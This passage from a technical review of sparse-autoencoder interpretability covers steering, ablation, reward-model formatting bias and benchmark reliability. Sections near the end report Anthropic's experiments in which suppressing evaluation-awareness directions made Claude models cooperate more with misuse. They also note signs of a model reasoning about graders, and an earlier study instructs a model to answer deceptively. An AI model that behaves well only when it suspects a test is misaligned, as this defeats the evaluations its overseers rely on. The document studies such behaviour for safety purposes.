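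The proof also allows F to be replaced by F plus any linear function, and the result may be a function that no trained network computes. A real model is one particular function, and training may well link what a latent tracks to what it does, since carrying the subject's number to the verb does little for a model's predictions unless later layers use it. The proof shows that observations alone cannot establish this link, but not how often the link is missing. The evidence on how often it is missing comes from tasks built from templates, so the question remains open for ordinary text, although the proof applies there too.

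The result is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because anyone who can run an SAE on a model normally has the model's weights and can compute gradients with one backward pass per prompt. Stopping at the discovery score is hard to justify when better evidence takes so little compute.

### Latents that respond to input and latents that affect output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain more concretely why a feature can track a property without controlling it. They distinguish latents that mainly respond to the model's input from latents that mainly affect its output. For each latent, they list the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it were fed straight to the output layer. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list.

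For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads "In my experience," and look at the listed token that the model then ranks highest. If this token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of N tokens, they compute

P = (1 − r/N) × p

The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without.

One latent in an early layer of Gemma-2 responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it strongly after "She saw a" made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in a later layer promotes "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

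In random samples of 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third. This suggests that comparing "author" with "authors" in an early layer will probably favour latents that recognise the plural noun, while a comparison just before the verb in a late layer is more likely to find latents that promote "are".

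Keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in steered text, from 0.5–0.6 per passage to 1.1–1.4. Part of this gain follows from the definition, because the score and the outcome concern the same tokens. A low output score does not prove that a latent has no effect. Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, but such a latent could still influence the verb through later layers without promoting any listed token itself.

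Conversely, a latent can have a high output score without tracking the property. A latent that promotes "are" would control the verb after "The authors near the senators" without representing the subject's number. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) similarly argues that common ways of selecting and validating latents do not generally separate abstract features from those tied to particular tokens.

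### Good detectors that steer badly, and some that steer well

Latents that align with a truth probe may also have little effect on a model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true. They ranked latents by how closely their directions aligned with a truth probe, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents, though chance would give fewer than one. Ablating latents that were on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Ablating equally large sets that ranked high only for probe alignment flipped 6%, and ablating random sets flipped 1%.

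The comparison slightly exaggerates the weakness of probes. A latent can be well aligned but never active, and ablating an inactive latent does nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues chose latents by their contribution to the probe's score, ablation flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the same number of the best-aligned latents. The more effective latents did not control honesty either. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve.

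In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly from the fifth layer on. Yet steering with the difference in means made the model invent more answers instead of fewer. One SAE latent was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not make the model decline to answer more often.

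For output format, the same study found a direction that both tracked and controlled the property. It separated answers wrapped in Markdown code marks from answers without them, and adding it removed the marks every time. However, Galeone and colleagues took this direction from the model's output weights, and it was nearly at right angles to the difference in means between the two kinds of prompt.

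Selecting features only because they track a property can also work. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They report that latents chosen only for tracking a tag were surprisingly good at steering the model towards that topic. Topics may be an easy case, since a latent that is active throughout posts about baseball has many chances to promote baseball words. A property such as whether an invented country exists has no comparable set of words to promote.

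### Where gradients fail too

Screening candidates with gradients takes little compute, but it can miss important parts of a model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared gradient estimates with real patching for the five attention heads with the largest effects. Depending on the model, the average error was 15% to 22% of the full range of effects on the indirect-object task and 42% to 69% on factual recall. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh by its real effect and 27th by its gradient estimate.

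They traced most of the error to the way later layers bend the response, and proposed adding a second-order term. If patching changes an activation by δ, the corrected estimate is

δ·∇F + ½ δ·(Mδ)

where M is the matrix of second derivatives of F, which describes how the slopes themselves change. A version that applies the correction in five smaller steps cut the error in Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8% to 3.5% on the indirect-object task, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual recall. Zhang and Wang tested the method mainly on attention heads and neurons, and the extra curvature of an SAE could add further error.

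The gradient estimate can fail for a group of latents even when it works for each latent alone. Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten latents on the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is". The summed gradient predictions implied that ablating either set would make "Italian" more likely, but its probability fell from 0.622 to 0.562 with one set and 0.593 with the other. A researcher who plans to ablate ten latents together therefore has to test them together, at the intended strength.

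## Testing features by intervention on benchmarks

The Markdown study, *SteerRM*, switched off ten latents at once and measured the result on a benchmark. This tests whether features found on minimal pairs matter for other text, but a good score can be misleading. The researcher has to choose the features before seeing the test results and check that they are active on the benchmark's text. The researcher also has to measure both the intended effect and side effects, and compare them with the effects of changing other features.

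### Choosing the features in advance

If a researcher tries 20 sets of latents that do nothing, and chance moves the benchmark score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best set will seem to raise the score by about 2.8 points on average. Using the test results to pick the layer, the strength or the number of latents inflates the gain in the same way. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025), a framework for measuring the effects of steering, avoids this by keeping separate data for finding and choosing directions.

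Sun and colleagues mostly kept their choices independent of RM-Bench. Their SAEs came from the base model Llama-3.1-8B, not from the reward models built on it, so they first measured how well the SAEs reproduced a reward model's activations on real chats. Reconstruction was good in the first ten layers but much worse in later layers, so they searched only the first ten. They did try between 5 and 50 latents on RM-Bench with one reward model. Average accuracy peaked at 30 latents, but their main results use 10 latents, so they don't seem to have picked the number that scored best.

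### Checking that the latents fire

Ablating a latent does nothing on texts where it is inactive. If the latent fires on only 30% of the benchmark, an effect of 10 points on those texts averages to 3 points overall. Steering adds its vector whether or not the latent is active, so it can have an effect even where ablation has none.

A latent can have a convincing label and still fail to fire on some of the text the label describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for this in Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, the researchers collected 15 passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They did not give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the latent, because a vague description could produce passages unrelated to what the latent detects.

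In a dictionary of about a million latents, 1,347 of those tested were easy to interpret by an automated measure. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the passages were at fault, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a latent with ones that had succeeded. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it.

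The problem affects about 6% of these latents, but the sample excluded about four fifths of the latents in this dictionary because they were rare or stopped firing when the passage was shortened. Sensitivity was also lower on average in larger dictionaries. One known cause is absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a latent for algebra might fire in place of one for mathematics. Ablating the mathematics latent would then not change how the model handles algebra.

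The equivalent check for a benchmark is to run the SAE on texts known to have the property and count how often the chosen latents fire. Markdown is an easy property to check because a program can find the markup.

### Switching off the Markdown latents

To rank latents, Sun and colleagues averaged each latent's activation over an answer's tokens and subtracted the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. They computed

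score = average difference / (spread of the differences + ε)

after rescaling the average and the spread to run from 0 to 1 across all layers. Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Like dividing by the standard deviation, this can rank a small but steady difference above a larger, more variable one. Most of the top-ranked latents were in layers 1 to 3. One responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type, and another to headings and code blocks in software documentation, so the latents do not all represent formatting in general.

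RM-Bench has three splits that differ in how the answers are formatted. Let c be the correct answer's lead in reward due to content, and b the bonus that a reward model gives for formatting. On the easy split, the correct answer usually has the better formatting, so its lead is c + b. On the normal split, both answers have the same formatting, so the lead is c. On the hard split, only the wrong answer has the formatting, so the lead is c − b. Reducing b should therefore lower easy accuracy, raise hard accuracy and leave normal accuracy unchanged. The table shows accuracy before and after the intervention, in per cent.

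| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
| Llama base | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| Llama Instruct | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard split and fell by 5.1 on the easy split. The models had been getting some easy questions right because of the formatting, so the fall isn't necessarily damage. Accuracy on the normal split fell by only 1.0 point, but it fell in all six models, so the intervention probably does a little real harm. The average gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5. By this measure, switching off ten latents removed about 30% of the influence of style.

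The normal split also helps to rule out the possibility that the intervention merely scrambled the scores. Scrambling would pull every accuracy towards 50%, which would raise Tulu's accuracy on the hard split. But enough scrambling to raise it from 33.9% to 44.2% would also have cut Tulu's accuracy on the normal split to about 59%, and that accuracy stayed at 73.6%.

The intervention also changes more than the ten latents, because Sun and colleagues replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the error term. In the layers they used, reconstruction alone changed a reward model's scores by 0.65 to 1.14. In their main results, they compare the method with the unmodified model and a simpler intervention, but not with reconstruction alone or ten random latents. Either control would show more directly how much of the gain came from the chosen latents.

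The simpler intervention subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer. It reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. In Skywork, it reversed the preference for formatting, with 20.8% accuracy on the easy split and 81.5% on the hard one. This comparison can't establish Sun and colleagues' conclusion that removing the bias requires breaking activations into latents. They subtracted the same vector from both formatted and plain answers, at full strength, at each layer. A weaker subtraction, or one that removed only the part of the activation along that vector's direction, might have done much better.

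The method also worked in a Gemma reward model, where hard accuracy rose by 5.7 points and normal accuracy fell by 0.1. On 200 mathematics and programming questions, adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Switching off politeness latents found in the same way raised it to 66.0%. This recovery is encouraging, but it amounts to ten questions.

### How many pairs, and from where

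Sun and colleagues repeated the search for Skywork with different numbers of synthetic pairs, and once with 500 pairs drawn from RM-Bench itself. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Pairs used in the search | Latents shared with the original ten | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 synthetic | 3 | −8.1 | −4.6 | +0.8 |
| 100 synthetic | 6 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
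| 500 synthetic | 10 | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| 1,000 synthetic | 9 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +6.8 |
| 500 from RM-Bench | 7 | −6.9 | −0.5 | +13.2 |

They describe the results as comparable once there are at least 100 pairs. This is roughly true of overall accuracy, but on the hard split, where the method is supposed to help, accuracy rose by 1.4 points with 100 pairs and 9.2 with 500. These two sets share six latents, so the other four must account for most of the difference, alone or in combination. The set from 1,000 pairs differs from the 500-pair set by only one latent, yet it gained 2.4 points less. Each row comes from one sample of pairs, so it is hard to say how much the results would change with another sample. Still, it seems that two sets of latents can overlap heavily without having similar effects.

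The runs with 50 and 100 pairs partly supply the missing control. They also replaced activations with reconstructions, but hard accuracy barely changed. Reconstruction alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 9.2-point gain, although the runs may have intervened in different layers.

The last row does not clearly show that more natural pairs find better latents, because these pairs came from RM-Bench, the benchmark that Sun and colleagues then used for the test. The search did not use which answers were correct, so this is milder than training on the test, but it could still favour latents for the particular markup and topics in RM-Bench. The extra 4.0 points could come from this match with the benchmark, from the pairs being more natural, or from chance. Drawing pairs from one half of RM-Bench and testing on the other would remove the overlap in questions, though not in style. A fairer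 test of naturalness would take the pairs from an unrelated collection of real answers.

The seven shared latents ranked near the top on both kinds of pair, so they respond to formatting in RM-Bench as well as in the synthetic answers. The comparison therefore also serves as a check that these seven fire on the benchmark.

### Measuring side effects

An intervention can greatly improve accuracy on the target cases while lowering it overall. When Sun and colleagues applied Skywork's ten latents to Tulu, hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points, far more than with Tulu's own latents. But easy accuracy fell by 37.7 points and normal accuracy by 10.4, and overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. The intervention removed Tulu's bias towards formatting, but also some of its ability to judge content.

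RM-Bench can reveal side effects on judging answers, but not on unrelated behaviour. Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods in three models on 17 datasets, covering matters such as bias, reasoning and flattery. They call unintended changes entanglement and measure them with

entanglement = √(average squared change over all datasets outside the target)

If steering changes four other scores by 2, −2, 0 and 8 points, the entanglement is √((4 + 4 + 0 + 64)/4), or about 4.2. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also stops random variation from cancelling, so even a harmless intervention gets a score above zero. Steering with random vectors would show how large this baseline is.

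Reasoning scores changed little, with entanglement below 2% whatever the researchers steered. Steering most affected moral and political judgements and social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations. A researcher who checked only that the model could still answer science questions would have missed these side effects. They also differed between models. Steering against statements that contradict the source text moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

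### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used templated pairs to study subject-verb agreement, but in another experiment they used real biographies both to search for features and to test them. They trained a classifier on activations from biographies of only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession always coincided, so the classifier could use either. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

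They then looked for latents that contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies, using gradients to estimate the effect of setting each to zero. They found 67 in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B. A person read the texts on which each latent was most active, along with the words it promoted, and judged 55 and 43 of them, respectively, irrelevant to profession. The researchers switched off the irrelevant latents, many of which had to do with gender, and in a further step retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

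The table shows the percentage of the classifier's answers that matched each label. For gender, 50% means the answers no longer depend on it.

| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random latents off | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Irrelevant latents off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
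| Irrelevant latents off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

The last two rows are nearly the same, even though the method never used a labelled biography of a female professor or a male nurse. Retraining could have made the classifier rely on gender again, since gender still predicted every training label, but it did not. The original classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than on average. In Gemma, accuracy for the worst-served combination of gender and profession rose from 18.2% to 92.9%.

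Human judgement did about as well as a method that used the balanced test set to pick the latents most responsible for detecting gender. In Pythia, both reached 88.5% accuracy on profession. In Gemma, the test-set method reached 80.8% and human judgement reached 76.0%.

The random control is weak, however, because nearly all latents in a dictionary are inactive on any given word, so switching off 55 random ones changes almost nothing. A better control would match the chosen latents for layer, how often they fire on biographies, and how much of the activation is lost when they are removed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a related concern from Korznikov and colleagues, who reported that dictionaries with random features match trained ones at editing a model's behaviour. The retrained classifier is stronger evidence, because damaging random information would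 not make it accurate for female professors.

### From natural text to constructed pairs

Researchers can also search natural text for features first and then test them on constructed pairs. Sofroniew and colleagues did something close to this when they took emotion vectors from stories and tested them on a sentence about doses of Tylenol, although a model had written the stories.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used this order for patterns in text, not for features inside a model. It studied two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, "never" is more common in contradictions (odds ratio 2.86), but this doesn't show that a model uses the word as a clue.

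They had a language model propose such patterns from unlabelled examples and write each as a small program that could check any text for it. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. GPT-4o then made minimal edits to remove each pattern without changing the relationship between the sentences. They used the program to confirm that the pattern was gone and another model to check the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern fell reliably from the original texts to the edited ones, the classifier was using the pattern.

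BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, but RoBERTa on six. The patterns linked to contradiction that misled BERT did not affect RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data. The test found no pattern that the models relied on when judging whether a review is positive, so it doesn't confirm every pattern the search finds.

The researchers also retrained the classifiers' last layer on data balanced for the confirmed patterns. This raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a templated test set designed to detect models that rely on shared words. Following the same order with latents would mean choosing them on ordinary text, then intervening on pairs where only the suspected property changes. This would show whether a latent responds to that property or to something that accompanies it in ordinary text.

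### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

Before releasing a model, Anthropic suppresses directions for evaluation awareness and repeats the behavioural tests. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic had already done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, using both SAE latents and contrasting prompts.

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports results for four vectors, each computed as the difference between activations on contrasting prompts. One vector uses prompts that describe the model as either "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" or "having a conversation with a user". Another uses prompts that introduce a scenario as either fictional or real. The other two use a varied set of prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* and differ in how the activations are recorded.

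Anthropic subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average length of a middle-layer activation. Much stronger steering produced garbled or odd text. For controls, Anthropic made vectors the same way from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These are better controls than inactive random latents because they disturb the model about as much as the tested vectors do.

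In automated audits, a model conducts many conversations with Claude and scores its conduct. Suppressing the "testing" vector had a moderate effect in these audits. Claude mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more, mainly by cooperating more with harmful requests from users and with harmful system prompts, the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. The steered model misbehaved more than an unmodified Claude Opus 4.5 but less than Sonnet 4.5.

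Anthropic gives two explanations. Claude may help with misuse more often in real use than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test. If the second is right, suppressing the vector removes a defence that would also work with real users. The train vectors can't separate these explanations, because they control only for general disturbance. A vector for suspicion of a user's motives, with no mention of tests, would be a more useful comparison. The choice of prompts also matters, because evaluation-awareness directions can pick up the format or framing of the text used to find them.

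In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. An automated system wrote the matched prompts for three vectors, which represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. This time, suppressing any of the three moderately increased misbehaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse, but the rate stayed below that of an unmodified Opus 4.6. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10.

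The same main effect appeared with new prompts and a new model, so it is less likely to have come from one odd pair of sentences. The two experiments used different scenarios, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

### When an intervention changes nothing

Several of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 showed no effect. Rates of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero under every vector, as did scores for flattery and for helping to deceive users. Scores on a biology benchmark did not change significantly. These results could mean that Claude behaves well whether or not it suspects a test, but there are other possible explanations.

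**Steering may not have removed Claude's awareness of being tested.** Anthropic checked this for the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Steering had nearly eliminated explicit remarks about being tested, but the oracle still found signs of unspoken awareness in a fairly large share of transcripts. The test therefore provides little evidence about what Claude would do with no suspicion at all.

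**The feature may be the wrong one.** A vector can separate two kinds of prompt without affecting the decision under study. One safeguard is a positive control, a case where the intervention should have a known effect. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes one in which researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes on the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code mainly during tests. They then steered it with a vector taken from the model before that training. The steered model acted as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a sure sign of a test. This shows the approach can work, though a habit that researchers deliberately trained may be easier to suppress than one that arose by itself.

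**The feature may be inactive or missing from the dictionary.** Anthropic used a tool similar to the oracle on training transcripts of Mythos Preview and found signs that the model was considering how a grader would judge its work, but found no SAE latent for this. Anthropic suspects that its SAEs had not learned one. If so, a researcher who ablated only the available latents could have found no effect and wrongly concluded that the model's thoughts about graders did not affect its behavior.

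**Other parts of the model may compensate for an ablation.** Marks and colleagues tested for this by removing their agreement circuits and keeping the rest of the model. Removing only a few of a circuit's nodes eliminated the models' ability to choose the right verb, so the remaining parts could not adequately compensate on that task. When single ablations have no effect, larger groups are worth trying, with matched random groups to show how much damage to expect.

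**The benchmark may be too noisy, or leave no room for change.** Suppose an intervention makes 7% of answers right that were wrong, and 5% wrong that were right. The true gain is 2 points. On 500 questions, the standard error is about

√((0.07 + 0.05 − 0.02²) / 500) = 0.015

or 1.5 points, so a gain of this size would often look like chance. With 5,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.5 points. More questions don't help if the score can hardly move. Blackmail was already near zero before steering, so that test could not have detected a further improvement, and it could miss an increase in something very rare.

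### How reliable are SAE benchmarks?

Researchers have also turned intervention tests into scores for comparing whole SAEs. Chanin audited several of these scores from SAEBench, a widely used collection, including two derived from Marks and colleagues' work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how much switching off the latents for an unwanted property reduces a classifier's bias, as in the biographies experiment. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off latents for one class, such as a profession, damages the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes.

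To measure noise, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of those scores, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Because s is estimated from five runs, two SAEs must differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The table gives results for one SAE of Gemma-2-2B. The number after each intervention score is how many latents the test switches off.

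| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probes using five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

A score with little noise can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin made artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on them. An SAE of that size should learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, and the rest serve as negative controls. A good score should track an SAE's true quality only on tasks about features the SAE could have learned.

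Probes largely passed. For single learnable features, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the match to the true features was 0.49 to 0.76, compared with 0.01 to 0.23 for the controls. TPP failed, since its correlation with ten latents was −0.03 for learnable features and 0.42 for the controls. SCR had no negative control because the rarer features seldom occur together, but Chanin tested it on a perfect SAE built from the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores (correlation −0.64). In real SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, TPP and SCR scores both fell during training when the test switched off 500 latents, as if training made the SAEs worse.

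Chanin recommends against using either score to evaluate SAEs. The probes were the most reliable alternative, but even they did not reliably separate similar versions of one design. These findings don't overturn the biographies result, because Marks and colleagues compared interventions within one SAE and found a large effect. After retraining, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose by 27 to 31 points on a test set where gender could not help predict profession. The audit concerns a harder use of the same procedure, deciding from small score differences which of two dictionaries has the better features.
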